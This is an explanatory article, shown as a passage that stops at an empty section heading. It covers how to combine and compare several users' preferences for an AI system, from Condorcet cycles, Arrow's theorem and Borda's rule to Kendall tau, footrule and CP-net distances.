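# Comparing and combining the preferences of several users of an AI system

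## Why several users' preferences are hard to combine

Preference aggregation is the task of turning several people's preferences into one decision or one ranking of the options. The field that studies it is social choice theory. Its classic problems come from French work on elections in the 1780s, and most of its examples still involve voters and candidates. The task also arises with AI systems, such as when an assistant serves a team whose members want different things from it, or when a company trains one model on many people's judgements. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) says that the usual account of alignment (making AI systems respect human preferences) leaves open how a developer should combine individual preferences after collecting them.

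### Preference orders and profiles

A preference order is one person's ranking of some options from best to worst. A≻B means that the person prefers A to B. An order may contain ties, and it may leave out comparisons on which the person has no view. Economists usually assume that a person can compare every pair of options. They also assume transitivity, which means that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. A profile is the collection of all users' orders. The number of possible profiles grows quickly. Three options allow thirteen orders when ties are included, so three people can produce 13³, or 2,197, different profiles, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014).

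A person's ranking gives ordinal information, which is the order of their preferences, but not cardinal information, which also includes how strong those preferences are. Two people can therefore submit the same ranking even if one barely cares and the other cares a great deal. The economist Kenneth Arrow thought that knowing the strengths would be no use, because nothing settles how strong one person's preference must be to offset another person's opposite preference. Maskin (2024), in *Borda’s Rule and Arrow’s Independence Condition*, adds that strength is hard to measure. An experimenter can test whether someone prefers x to y by offering them the choice, but can test the strength of that preference only with lotteries, which reveal the person's attitude to risk instead. People also have a motive to exaggerate how strong their preferences are.

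Three tasks are easy to confuse. The first is comparing two users by measuring how far apart their rankings are. The second is combining all the users' rankings into a single ranking or a single choice. The third is judging how well that combined result represents each user. A measure such as the Kendall tau distance, which counts the pairs of options that two rankings put in opposite orders, can be used in all three tasks, but success at one does not guarantee success at another.

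### Eleven users and one health question

Suppose that eleven people share an assistant, and that a question comes up about a treatment on which medical opinion is divided. The assistant can give a direct answer (A), give an answer with warnings (B) or refer the person to a doctor (C). The eleven users have these orders:

| Number of users | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | A, direct answer | B, answer with warnings | C, referral |
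| 5 | B, answer with warnings | C, referral | A, direct answer |

In pairwise votes, A beats both B and C by 6–5, and B beats C by 11–0. The majority order is therefore A≻B≻C, and A is the Condorcet winner, meaning that a majority prefers it to each other option.

These preferences are simple to combine, but it is harder to say whether the result represents the group. The majority order is exactly the order of the six, and its top choice is the other five's last choice, while everyone ranks B first or second. If just one of the six switched to the order of the five, B and C would each beat A by 6–5, and A would drop from first place to last. Whether A is the right policy for this group may also depend on facts that the profile does not contain, such as how strongly each user feels. The six may only mildly prefer to do without warnings, while the five think a bare answer dangerous. Or the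 six may feel strongly because warnings have put them off treatment they needed.

### Majorities that run in a circle

The eleven users have a majority order, but some groups have none. Three other users of the same assistant might have the orders A≻B≻C, B≻C≻A and C≻A≻B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Each user's preferences are consistent, but the majority preferences form a cycle, so no option is best. The Marquis de Condorcet published this paradox in 1785.

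A designer who overlooks the cycle can still get an answer by holding the votes one after another, but the outcome then depends on the order. If the first vote is between A and B and the second is between the winner and C, the assistant refers people to a doctor. If the first vote is between B and C and the second is between the winner and A, it answers directly.

The eleven users hold two of those three orders. The third, C≻A≻B, belongs to someone who wants a referral, would otherwise take a straight answer, and likes the hedged answer least. Adding two such people to the eleven would be enough to create a cycle. A would beat B by 8–5, B would beat C by 11–2, and C would beat A by 7–6.

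How often cycles occur with real users is hard to say. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that, with at least three people judging n responses, the probability of a cycle is at least $1 - c_1 e^{-c_2 n}$ for some constants $c_1$ and $c_2$, so a cycle becomes almost certain as n grows. The basic proof assumes that each person ranks the responses at random, with all orders equally likely, and a second version lets some responses be more popular than others. Real users agree with one another far more than random rankings do, so the result is better read as a reason to expect cycles somewhere in a long list of responses than as an estimate of how likely they are in a short list like A, B and C.

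### Arrow's theorem

Majority voting might simply be the wrong rule. Condorcet and his contemporary Jean-Charles de Borda had each studied particular rules and looked at their properties. Arrow went the other way in 1951. He wrote down properties that a rule for combining orders ought to have, and asked which rules have them. In the form that is now standard there are five:

- Unrestricted domain: the rule gives a result for every possible profile, however strange the orders in it.
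- Social ordering: the result is always a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
- Weak Pareto: if every user strictly prefers one option to another, as all eleven prefer B to C, the combined ranking agrees.
- Nondictatorship: there is no single user whose strict preferences the combined ranking follows in every profile.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the combined ranking of A and B depends only on how each user ranks A against B, and not on where anyone puts C.

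Arrow proved that no rule meets all five conditions when there are more than two options. Majority voting breaks the second condition whenever it produces a cycle. Copying one user's order avoids cycles but breaks the fourth condition.

Borda's rule meets the first four conditions but fails independence, as the eleven users' rankings show. An option's Borda score is its average share of wins when users compare it with each other option. B wins 5 of 11 comparisons with A and all 11 with C, an average of 73%. A scores 55% and C scores 23%, so Borda's rule puts B first, although the majority put A first. If the six users in that majority instead report A≻C≻B, A still scores 55%, but B falls to 45% and C rises to 50%. A now wins, even though no user has changed how they rank A against B. The six could misreport their rankings on purpose to get this result. Borda is said to have replied to this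 criticism that his scheme was meant for honest people.

There is a good case for requiring independence, because it prevents spoilers. Maskin illustrates this with a stylised version of the 2016 Republican primaries in the United States. Donald Trump wins with 40% of first places, although 60% of voters prefer John Kasich to Trump, because Marco Rubio takes some first places that would otherwise go to Kasich. But Maskin argues that the condition is stricter than it needs to be. Where a person ranks a third option is evidence of how strongly they prefer one option to another. If z sits between x and y, the expected gap between x and y is larger than if z sits above or below both. Maskin's weaker condition therefore requires the group's ranking of x and y to stay the same only when every user keeps the same preference between x and y and the same number of options between them. This still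 prevents spoilers, and Borda's rule is the only rule that satisfies it together with some mild conditions that nearly every rule in use meets.

In the health example, the five place C between B and A, while the six place nothing between A and B. By Maskin's reasoning, this is some evidence that the five care more about the choice between A and B. It is also why Borda's rule produces the result they prefer. The inference assumes that the observer has no advance reason to treat the options differently. That is reasonable for someone choosing a rule before knowing what it will decide, but less reasonable for a designer who already knows that A means leaving out the warnings.

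A designer can get around the theorem by giving up independence, or by no longer requiring the rule to work for every profile. In the health example, the options run from least to most cautious in the order A, B, C. Each of the eleven people has a favourite point on that line and likes options less the further they are from it. Such preferences are called single-peaked. Duncan Black showed in 1948 that when an odd number of people have single-peaked preferences along the same line, majority voting always yields an order, and its top option is the median person's favourite. In this example, that option is A. The order C≻A≻B is not single-peaked, because it puts the middle option last. Majority voting therefore cannot produce cycles when caution is the only thing at stake, but a designer has to know that this is the case.

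Users can also supply more than an order. If each user gives every option a grade, such as "good" or "poor", and the rule ranks options by their median grade, versions of all five conditions hold for an odd number of users. Arrow acknowledged in a 2012 interview that his theorem does not cover this possibility. It works only if the users mean roughly the same thing by the grades. If their thresholds may differ widely, the grades add no information to the orders, and a closely related impossibility result applies. Similarly, Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that knowing the strengths of people's preferences (cardinal information) does not help unless one person's strengths can be compared with another's.

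A particular group may still have a sensible answer. Arrow's theorem applies to rules that must handle every possible preference profile, and many actual profiles cause no difficulty.

### A known group and a pool of annotators

The problem arises for AI systems in two quite different settings. In one, the system advises a group whose members it can tell apart, such as a hiring committee. The members have roles, can be asked again, and can agree openly on whose view counts for what. The group also makes decisions repeatedly. AIhub's *Proportional aggregation of preferences for sequential decision making* (2024) describes how the same majority can dictate every decision if the option with the most supporters wins every round, and how the minority may then stop taking part. With the eleven users, the same six would get their way on every question that split them like this one.

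Current assistants are poorly equipped for such groups. In *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) attribute this to training data and chat formats designed for one user, so messages from several people reach the model as a single user's text with names attached. They define the task as choosing the action $a$ that maximises $\sum_i w_i U_i(a)$, where $U_i$ is the benefit to user $i$ and $w_i$ is that user's weight, subject to rules about authority and confidentiality. They tested 26 models in simulated office situations, such as one where a chief executive halts a project and an engineer asks to continue it. Even leading models often failed to keep their priorities stable when users' aims conflicted. The experimenters fixed in advance who outranked whom and what each person could see, so the tests measured how well a model follows a rule for settling conflicts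 that others have chosen.

The other setting is training, where developers show annotators a prompt and two possible answers, and each annotator picks the better one. The developers then fit a reward model, a function r that scores every answer so that differences in score predict the annotators' choices. In the common Bradley–Terry version, the probability that an annotator prefers answer y to answer y′ is $1/(1+e^{-(r(y)-r(y'))})$. If the scores are equal, the annotator is equally likely to pick either answer, and the wider the gap, the more likely the annotator is to pick the higher-scoring one. Finally, the developers adjust the language model so that its answers score highly, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. This process is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

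Developers fit scores to annotators' judgements of a small sample of prompts and answers, then apply those scores to prompts, answers and users outside that sample. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains that the usual approach treats annotators as interchangeable and their disagreements as noise around a shared truth. This is harmless when people largely agree. When they don't, fitting one score amounts to combining their preferences, and under idealised conditions the scores rank answers as Borda's rule would. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) adds that pooling labels from an unrepresentative group of contractors produces a model that follows an implicit rule of this sort rather than society's preferences. The labels also don't record how strongly annotators prefer an answer, so an even split between two answers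 looks the same whether every annotator is indifferent or two camps feel strongly in opposite directions.

### Where the distance approach came from

A project led by Francesca Rossi, a computer scientist then at the University of Padova, brought the measurement of distances between preference orders into AI ethics. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety Constraints and Ethical Principles in Collective Decision Making Systems* lists a recommended grant of $275,000 and describes the project's aim as replacing preference aggregation with a "fusion" of preferences, moral values, ethical principles and safety constraints. Rossi's partners included the psychologist Joshua Greene and the philosopher John Tasioulas.

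In the project's founding paper, *Embedding Ethical Principles in Collective Decision Support Systems*, Greene, Rossi and colleagues (2016) observe that a rule which combines only preferences may pick an outcome that follows no ethical principle. They ask whether a system could treat its ethical principles as the preferences of an extra, imaginary participant or needs another way to represent them, and they leave the question open. They also list differences between AI problems and elections. An election has many voters and few candidates, while an AI system may have a few users and an enormous number of options, each a combination of features. Users' preference orders may be incomplete or uncertain, and the system has to compute a result in reasonable time. The paper, which won a prize for visionary ideas at a leading AI conference (Wright, 2016, *Great Innovative Idea*), does not propose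 a distance.

That idea appeared in the project's other work. In the 2016 talk *Moral Preferences*, Rossi described a moral code as a ranking of preference orders, with a distance to measure how far an action departs from the code. In *Modelling Ethical Theories Compactly* (2017), Loreggia, Rossi and Venable credit the underlying idea to Sen, who argued in 1974 that morality requires judgement among preferences. They suggest ranking preference orders by their distance from a moral reference order, but found little earlier work on defining such a distance for the compact models that AI systems use. Rossi's January 2017 slides, *Safety Constraints and Ethical Principles in Collective Decision Making Systems*, still listed "Morality as a distance between preference orderings" under future directions.

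These proposals measure how far a person's ranking is from a standard that the designers take to be right, so a large distance counts as a moral failing. There is no such standard for comparing two users of a shared assistant. The five who want warnings are as far from the six as the six are from them, so the distance alone is not a reason for either group to change its ranking.

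## Measuring how far apart two preference orders are

A designer has to define "close" before looking for the preference order closest to everyone's. Several definitions are in use, and which users count as alike sometimes depends on the definition.

A distance gives every pair of preference orders a number and meets four conditions, which Rey and Rey (2022), in *FEN-Hedonic Games with Distance-Based Preferences*, state in their standard form:

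- Non-negativity: the number is never below zero.
- Identity: the number is zero if the two orders are the same, and only then.
- Symmetry: the first order is as far from the second as the second is from the first.
- Triangle inequality: going from one order to another by way of a third is never shorter than going directly.

The triangle inequality gives "close" its ordinary meaning. If two users are both near a third, they cannot be very far from each other.

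### Counting reversed pairs

The Kendall tau distance counts the pairs of options that two orders rank in opposite ways. In the health example, the six (A≻B≻C) and the five (B≻C≻A) disagree about A and B and about A and C, but agree about B and C, so the distance between their orders is 2.

This number is also the fewest swaps of neighbouring options needed to turn one order into the other. For example, turning A≻B≻C into B≻C≻A takes two swaps. Swapping A with B gives B≻A≻C, and then swapping A with C gives B≻C≻A.

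Dividing the number of pairs that two users order differently by $n(n-1)/2$, the total number of pairs among n options, gives a normalised distance between 0 and 1. This is the probability that the users disagree about a pair picked at random, and it is 2/3 for the two groups. *Soft Condorcet Optimization for Ranking of General Agents* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2025) uses this distance to check a fast method of ranking AI agents. Across 865 sets of votes, the method's rankings were on average between 0 and 0.043 away from the best possible ones, so they differed on average on at most about four pairs in a hundred.

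### Measuring how far each option moves

Spearman's footrule adds up how many places each option moves between the two orders. Between the six and the five, A moves two places and B and C move one each, so the footrule is 4. Some authors halve it. The Euclidean distance squares each move, adds the squares and takes the square root, which here gives $\sqrt{4+1+1}=\sqrt{6}$, or about 2.45. Squaring makes one long move count for more than several short ones with the same total.

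These are the distances from the six users' order to every other order without ties:

| Order compared with A≻B≻C | Kendall tau | Footrule | Euclidean |
|---|---|---|---|
| B≻A≻C | 1 | 2 | 1.41 |
| A≻C≻B | 1 | 2 | 1.41 |
| B≻C≻A (the five) | 2 | 4 | 2.45 |
| C≻A≻B | 2 | 4 | 2.45 |
| C≻B≻A | 3 | 4 | 2.83 |

By the footrule, the five are as far from the six as possible, just as far as someone who reverses all of the six's preferences. The other two measures put the five closer to the six than that person is. In *Toward Case-Based Preference Elicitation*, Ha and Haddawy (1998) noticed the same thing with three people choosing between a basketball game, a film and a blues pub, and left open which measure is best.

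The measures cannot drift arbitrarily far apart. Persi Diaconis and Ronald Graham proved in 1977 that the footrule F always lies between one and two times the Kendall tau distance K:

$$K \le F \le 2K$$

The two groups are at the upper limit, with F = 4 and K = 2. Long reversed lists come close to the lower limit. For example, reversing ten options gives F = 50 and K = 45.

The two measures can still give different answers about which users are closest. Suppose the assistant can also decline to answer (D), and one user has the order A≻B≻C≻D. A second user has C≻D≻A≻B and a third has D≻B≻C≻A. The second user is closer to the first by Kendall tau distance (4, versus 5 for the third user), but the third is closer by footrule distance (6, versus 8 for the second).

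### The axioms behind Kendall tau

One way to choose a measure is to write down what it should do and see which measures qualify. John Kemeny did this in 1959, and published the proof with Laurie Snell in 1962. Can and Storcken (2013), in *A re-characterization of the Kemeny distance*, set out his five requirements:

- Metric: the measure meets the four conditions above.
- Betweenness: if one order lies between two others, the distances to it add up exactly to the distance between those two. For orders without ties, "between" means agreeing with at least one of the two on every pair.
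- Neutrality: relabelling the options does not change any distance.
- Reducibility: removing options that both orders place identically at the top or the bottom does not change the distance.
- Normalisation: the smallest distance between two different orders is 1.

Only one measure satisfies Kemeny's conditions. For orders without ties, it is twice the Kendall tau distance, because Kemeny's unit is a change from a strict preference to a tie, which is half of a reversal.

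Dropping reducibility changes nothing, because the other requirements already imply it. It seems like the requirement to dispute, since it makes a disagreement at the bottom of a list count as much as the same disagreement at the top. In *A Novel Distance-Based Approach to Constrained Rank Aggregation*, Farnoud, Milenkovic and Touri (2012) proved the implication for orders without ties and conjectured it for orders with ties, which Can and Storcken proved.

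The core of both proofs is a comparison of the two shortest ways to turn A≻B≻C into C≻B≻A. One passes through B≻A≻C and B≻C≻A, with swaps at the top, bottom and top. The other passes through A≻C≻B and C≻A≻B, with swaps at the bottom, top and bottom. By neutrality, the distance between two orders one swap apart can depend only on the swap's position, so let it be $t$ for a top swap and $b$ for a bottom swap. Betweenness makes both routes as long as the direct distance, so $2t+b=2b+t$, and therefore $t=b$.

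Anyone who thinks that the top of a list matters more therefore has to reject betweenness or neutrality. Betweenness is a stronger condition than it sounds, because it requires every direct route between two orders to have the same length. The footrule does not satisfy it. B≻A≻C lies between A≻B≻C and C≻B≻A, and its footrule distances from them add up to 2 + 4 = 6, but the footrule distance between those two orders is 4.

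Neutrality is a natural requirement in an election, where a rule that favoured a named candidate would be unfair. It is harder to defend for an assistant's answers, because a designer may have good reason to think that a disagreement over whether to answer directly or refer someone to a doctor matters more than one over the wording of a warning. Can and Storcken describe a distance that counts twice every disagreement involving one chosen option. It violates neutrality but meets all the other requirements.

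Normalisation only fixes the unit, so little depends on it.

### Ties and missing comparisons

A user who is indifferent between A and B only partly disagrees with someone who prefers A. Such a pair is usually given a penalty p between 0 and 1. *Multiagent Evaluation under Incomplete Information* (2019) defines the distance between two orders as a sum over all pairs of options, where a pair adds 1 if the orders rank it in opposite ways, p if one order ties it and the other doesn't, and 0 otherwise.

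An example with two options shows that the penalty p must be at least 0.5 to satisfy the triangle inequality. Suppose one user prefers A to B, a second is indifferent and a third prefers B to A. The first and third users are 1 apart, and each is p from the second, so the triangle inequality requires $1 \le 2p$. With p = 0.3, the route through the indifferent user has length 0.6, which is shorter than the direct distance of 1. With p = 0, the indifferent user is at distance 0 from both of the others, even though they have opposite preferences.

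According to *Kendall Tau Sequence Distance* (2019), any p from 0.5 to 1 gives a proper distance, while smaller positive values give only a "near metric". Such a measure can still be useful. In *Comparing Top k Lists* (2003), Fagin, Kumar and Sivakumar showed that several measures satisfy only a looser version of the triangle inequality, but each stays within constant multiples of a true distance.

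Kemeny's axioms set p, the distance between a tie and a strict preference, at 0.5, where a full reversal counts as 1. A tie lies between the two opposite preferences, so by betweenness its distances to them add up to 1, and by neutrality and symmetry those distances are equal. Ha and Haddawy instead treat a tie against a strict preference as a full conflict, so p = 1. That is also a proper distance, but it puts an indifferent user as far from a user with either preference as two users with opposite preferences are from each other.

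A missing comparison differs from a tie because a user who hasn't been asked about C may have a firm view of it. Ha and Haddawy average the distance over every complete order that fits what the user has said. If a user has said only that A≻B, the possible orders are A≻B≻C, A≻C≻B and C≻A≻B. Their Kendall tau distances from the six (A≻B≻C) are 0, 1 and 2, which average 1. Their distances from the five (B≻C≻A) are 2, 3 and 2, which average about 2.33. Counting the two missing pairs as ties with p = 0.5 would make the distance from the five 2. The average is higher because knowing that A beats B makes it more likely that A also beats C.

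Averaging violates the identity condition, since two users who have both said only A≻B are a positive distance apart. Ha and Haddawy think this is right for two different people, because their full orders may well differ. They also suggest reporting the smallest and largest possible distances, which in this example are 0 and 2 from the six, and 2 and 3 from the five. This range is better than the average for cautious comparisons because it shows how much the missing answers could change the distance.

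Users may also name only a favourite. *Metric geometry for ranking-based voting* (2026) compares two ways to score the options they leave out: giving each the average of the remaining places, or treating all of them as last. For a user who names only A, the footrule distance from the six is 1 either way. The distance from the five is 4 with averaging and 5 if B and C both count as last. Counting unranked options as last assumes that the user dislikes them, which may be fair to a voter who has studied the candidates but not to a user who got bored with the form.

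### Where a disagreement occurs

Even when two users have ranked every option, a count of reversed pairs can miss how much their choices would differ as the available options vary. Nishimura and Ok (2022), in *A class of dissimilarity semimetrics for preference relations*, compare swapping the top two of five ranked options with swapping the bottom two. Each swap produces an order at a Kendall tau distance of 1 from the original. Swapping the top two changes the person's choice from all eight sets that contain both, while swapping the bottom two changes it only when no other options are available.

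Nishimura and Ok therefore propose going through every set of two or more options and counting the options in each that only one of the two people would choose. On this measure, the top swap scores 16 and the bottom swap scores 2. In the health example, the six and the five choose differently from every set except the one with only B and C.

Nishimura and Ok's measure also treats people without opinions differently from Kemeny's distance. With four options, Kemeny's distance places someone who cannot compare any of them as far from a given order as someone who only swaps its second and last options. On Nishimura and Ok's measure, the person without opinions is about twice as far away, at 17 against 8, because every available option counts as a possible choice for that person.

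Counting all sets equally is an assumption too. If the assistant can always offer all three answers, only users' first choices affect what they get. If a policy often forbids direct answers, the choice between B and C matters most, and the six and the five rank those two the same way.

The distance also ignores how similar the options are. Suppose a designer splits the answer with warnings into two versions, one with the warning at the start (B1) and one with it at the end (B2). Two users who disagree only about the order of B1 and B2 are then as far apart as two who disagree only about the top two places in A≻B≻C, although the first pair would hardly notice if they got each other's preferred answer.

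Splitting an option also changes distances between people who don't care about the split. If everyone ranks B1 just above B2, the six and the five disagree on three pairs out of six, and their normalised distance falls from 67% to 50% even though nobody has changed their mind. This matters for AI systems because the designer usually writes the list of options and can divide them as finely as they like.

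### Adding weights

Kumar and Vassilvitskii (2010), in *Generalized Distances between Rankings*, designed weighted distances for cases like these. Their field was web search, where an error in the first result does more harm than one in the ninth, and where swapping two nearly identical pages does almost none. Their general formula adds up, over the reversed pairs,

$$w_x\, w_y\, \bar p_x\, \bar p_y\, D_{xy}$$

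Here $w_x$ is the importance of option x, $\bar p_x$ is the average penalty per place for moving x from its position in one order to its position in the other, and $D_{xy}$ is how different x and y are. If all of these equal 1, the formula gives the ordinary Kendall tau distance. They weighted the footrule to match and proved that the two generalised measures are within a factor of three of each other.

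Weighting the options by importance can change the distance a great deal. If A, B and C have importance 1, 2 and 3, the distance between the group of six and the group of five is 1×2 + 1×3 = 5. A complete reversal would score 11, so the groups are 45% of the way to total disagreement. If the importance is 3, 2 and 1 instead, the same orders have a distance of 9 out of 11, or 82%.

Position weights set how much a move between neighbouring places counts. If the move between first and second place has weight 1 and the move between second and third has weight 0.5, swapping the top two options gives a distance of 1. Swapping the bottom two gives 0.25, because the 0.5 is multiplied in once for each option. The six and the five are 1.125 apart on this measure. Kemeny's betweenness condition requires the steps along every direct route between two orders to add up to the distance between them, and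 Farnoud and colleagues require this of at least one route. Their distance is the smallest total weight of any series of swaps that turns one order into the other, which puts the groups 1.5 apart with the same weights. A designer who has chosen the weights therefore still has to choose how to combine them.

Setting the dissimilarity $D_{xy}$ close to zero for B1 and B2 solves most of the problem with that pair, because swapping them then adds almost nothing to the distance. The split still affects everyone else, because disagreements about the order of A and B1 and the order of A and B2 count separately. Also giving B1 and B2 each half the importance of the original B brings the distance between the six and the five back to about two-thirds of the maximum.

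None of these numbers can come from the users' orders alone. A designer can estimate some of them from facts, such as how often each answer is available or how many people would notice the difference between two warnings. Others depend on what the designer thinks users are owed. With top-heavy weights, an option can rank high overall despite a few very low placings. Farnoud and colleagues count this as a benefit and describe it as eliminating negative outliers. In the health example, the low placings come from the five users who put the direct answer last. If they did so because they think it dangerous, a careful designer should not discount their view, and the weights should probably be heavier at the bottom. Farnoud and colleagues allow for such weights and note that readers of a long ranking may care about both ends.

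Leaving the weights out is no way around this, since equal weights also state that all places and all options matter equally. It does have the advantage that everyone can see what the designer assumed. (Weights on options and positions are separate from user weights, which say how much each person counts.)

### Finding a user's nearest neighbour

Ha and Haddawy wanted to measure the distance between preference orders because asking someone for their full preferences takes too long for a decision like choosing a film. They proposed asking a new user a few questions, finding the earlier user whose preferences are closest, and filling the gaps with that person's answers.

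Their measure is the probability that two users disagree about a random pair of options, which is the normalised Kendall tau distance when there are no ties. They extended it to choices between lotteries, where two people who rank the outcomes identically can still be some distance apart because their attitudes to risk differ. When a new user has answered only a few questions, they average over all the complete orders consistent with those answers. The number of such orders can grow exponentially with the number of options, so they estimate the average from random samples. To draw each sample, a program starts from a consistent order and repeatedly picks two neighbouring options, swapping them only if the new order still agrees with the user's answers.

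A test of the idea used MovieFinder, a program that recommends films. Researchers interviewed ten graduate students to get their full preferences over 50 films. They then replayed one student's interview and, as the answers came in, measured the distance between the preferences given so far and those of each of the ten students. At the start all ten were equally distant. The set of closest matches shrank with more answers, as the researchers had expected.

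This is a weak test of the proposal because the student's own preferences were among the ten, so the search could find a perfect match. A new user has no such match, and the paper does not report how well the nearest other student's tastes predicted the missing answers. The finding about which questions to ask may be more useful. If half of the films are action films and half are dramas, one answer about genre can settle 625 of the 1,225 pairs.

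### Comparing a model's choices with a user's order

A distance can also measure how well an AI system follows a user's preferences. *Implementing Rational Choice Functions with LLMs and Measuring Their Alignment* (Karnysheva, Drescher and Klakow, 2025) does this for a car's voice assistant that decides which object is most relevant to a trip. If it is raining at the destination, the assistant might remind the driver to take an umbrella. A driver who also has a raincoat may not care which of the two they bring, so a good system has to reproduce ties as well as preferences.

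The study used 40 objects, 23 situations that varied in destination and weather, and a single model user, who sorted the objects into an average of between three and four tied groups. Karnysheva and colleagues tested three models from 2023, GPT-4, Gemini Pro and Llama 2, and compared several ways of getting an order from them. In the pointwise method, the model gives each object a score. In the two pairwise methods, it compares objects two at a time, in both orders, because its answer may depend on which object comes first.

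The pairwise methods differ in how they handle contradictory answers. Pairwise scoring gives an object one point for each object it beats and half a point for each tie, much as Borda's rule does. The component method treats objects in a cycle as tied. For example, if the model prefers the umbrella to the jacket, the jacket to the keys and the keys to the umbrella, all three are tied.

Karnysheva and colleagues used two measures. One is the share of the user's strict preferences that the system reproduces. The other is the Kendall tau distance with p = 0.5, on which lower is better. They report the best-scoring prompts for each measure, so the two sets of results come partly from different prompts:

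| Method | Strict preferences reproduced (GPT-4, Gemini, Llama 2) | Distance (GPT-4, Gemini, Llama 2) | Average number of tied groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise scoring | 85%, 84%, 68% | 241.5, 253.5, 254.1 | 20.7 |
| Component method | 14%, 11%, 1% | 170.7, 167.4, 176.9 | 1.65 |
| Pointwise | 67%, 58%, 54% | 191.6, 208.0, 182.1 | 3.95 |

Asking for the whole ranking at once mostly failed. GPT-4 gave a valid list in 7 of the 23 situations, Gemini in 2 and Llama 2 in none.

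The component method has the smallest distances, and Karnysheva and colleagues recommend it for systems that need to match both preferences and ties. The best distance in the study, 167, is far below the 568 they give for a reversed version of the user's preferences, but only about 5% below the 176.9 of the method's Llama 2 version. That version sorted the 40 objects into 1.04 groups on average, so it had no preference in almost every situation and would be useless for deciding what to remind the driver about. Its distance is still smaller than every result for the other two methods.

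The penalty explains much of this. With p = 0.5, tying two objects adds at most half a point to the distance, and it adds nothing if the user ties them too, as this user often does. Pairwise scoring produces about 20 groups where the user has three or four, so it often separates objects that the user considers equal, and each such pair adds half a point. Yet a driver who is indifferent between an umbrella and a raincoat is no worse off if the assistant always suggests the umbrella, while a driver who wants an umbrella is worse off if the assistant ranks the keys equally. A symmetric distance must penalize both errors equally. That is reasonable when comparing two users, because neither is the standard for the other, but much less so when comparing a user with the system that is supposed to serve them.

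## Comparing preferences over options with many features

The distances described so far require each user's ranking of every option. This is reasonable when an assistant has three kinds of answer to choose from, but real answers vary in many ways at once. An answer can include a warning or not, suggest seeing a doctor or not, and be long or short. With m yes-or-no features, there are $2^m$ possible answers. Li and Kazimipour (2018), in *An Efficient Algorithm To Compute Distance Between Lexicographic Preference Trees*, point out that five features give 32 options and 496 pairs to compare. Ten features give 1,024 options and 523,776 pairs, and twenty give more than a million options. Nobody can rank that many, so a designer has to work from a shorter description of what each user wants.

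### CP-nets

Much of the research uses the CP-net (conditional preference network), a set of statements of the form "all else being equal, I prefer this to that". Some statements hold only under a condition, such as "if the meal is meat, I prefer red wine to white". This statement compares two meat meals that differ only in the wine. Each feature has a table of preferences over its values, with one row for every combination of values of the features those preferences depend on.

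Suppose an assistant's answers can be long or short, and can come with or without a warning. Ana prefers a warning to none and a long answer to a short one, whatever the other feature is. Ben also prefers a warning, but he wants a long answer if there is a warning and a short one if there isn't.

To get from these statements to an order, start with any answer and change one feature to a value the user likes less. Researchers call this a worsening flip. One answer ranks above another if a chain of worsening flips leads from the first to the second. Ben's statements give a complete order:

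warning, long ≻ warning, short ≻ no warning, short ≻ no warning, long

Ana's best answer is the long one with a warning, and her worst is the short one without. No chain connects the other two answers (a short one with a warning and a long one without), so her order is only partial. She may have a firm view on whether to give up the warning for more detail, but a CP-net cannot record it, so the missing ranking doesn't imply that she is indifferent. The advantage of a CP-net is that ten unconditional statements are enough to describe a user's preferences over 1,024 answers.

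### Why the exact distance is hard to compute

The 2017 work on moral preferences found little research on distances between compact models like these. *On the Distance Between CP-nets* (Loreggia, Mattei and colleagues, 2018) defines such a distance by extending the Kendall tau distance to the orders that CP-nets produce. A pair of options that only one of the users compares adds the penalty p, as a tie does. The distance is the total divided by the number of pairs that at least one of the users compares.

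With p = 0.5, the distance between Ana's and Ben's preferences is 1.5/6 = 0.25. Their disagreement about length when there is no warning adds 1, and the pair that Ben ranks but Ana does not adds 0.5. The total is divided by six because all six pairs count.

Computing this distance for larger CP-nets means going through the full orders, and each extra feature roughly quadruples the number of pairs of options. Comparing even one pair can be hard, because the chain of worsening flips between the two options can be exponentially long. Loreggia and colleagues show that, unless P = NP, no algorithm can decide in polynomial time whether the distance between two CP-nets is zero. (P = NP is the conjecture that every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. Most computer scientists think it is false.) They suspect, but did not prove, that the distance is still hard to compute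 when all users' preferences depend on the features in a compatible order.

### Two approximations

Loreggia and colleagues therefore proposed two substitutes that use only the tables. The first, O-CPD, needs an order of the features in which nobody's preference about a feature depends on a later one. For Ana and Ben, that order is warning first and length second. If a third user wanted warnings only on long answers, no such order would exist, because Ben's preference about length depends on whether there is a warning, and this user's preference about the warning depends on length.

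The calculation first puts the users' preferences into tables of the same shape. Ana's preference for long answers becomes two identical rows, one for answers with a warning and one for answers without. The calculation then completes each user's partial order by comparing answers on the first feature, and using later features only to compare answers that are the same on the earlier ones. For Ana, this ranks the short answer with a warning above the long answer without one. O-CPD is the normalised Kendall tau distance between the completed orders, which for Ana and Ben is 1/6, or about 0.17.

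A program doesn't have to write the orders out. Each row on which the users differ adds

$$2^{f+(m-1)-q}$$

reversed pairs, where f is the number of features that come later and q is the number of features that the row's preference depends on. Dividing the total by the number of pairs, $2^{m-1}(2^m-1)$, gives the distance.

The second substitute, I-CPD, doesn't need a shared order. It gives each differing row a weight of $2^{m-1-q+s}$, where s is the number of features whose preferences depend on the row's feature. It then adds up the weights and compares the total with the total for a complete reversal. A feature therefore counts for more if other preferences depend on it.

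How differently the two behave is easiest to see with three features and no conditions. Let the features be warning, referral and length, in that order, and compare Ana with users who agree with her except on the features listed:

| Features in dispute | Exact distance (p = 0.5) | O-CPD | I-CPD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 0.38 | 0.57 | 0.33 |
| Referral | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.33 |
| Length | 0.38 | 0.14 | 0.33 |
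| Referral and length | 0.63 | 0.43 | 0.67 |

The exact distance weights the features equally, but O-CPD gives the warning four times the weight of the length. Under O-CPD, the user who disagrees with Ana about two features is even closer to her than the user who disagrees only about the warning. However many features there are, a disagreement about the first alone makes O-CPD at least one half. With ten features, a disagreement about the last alone makes it about 0.001.

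That weighting would be right for users who care more about warnings than about all the other features combined, but their CP-nets don't record whether they do. When nobody has conditional preferences, every order of the features is allowed, so whoever runs the calculation chooses which feature gets half the weight.

### The 2018 experiment

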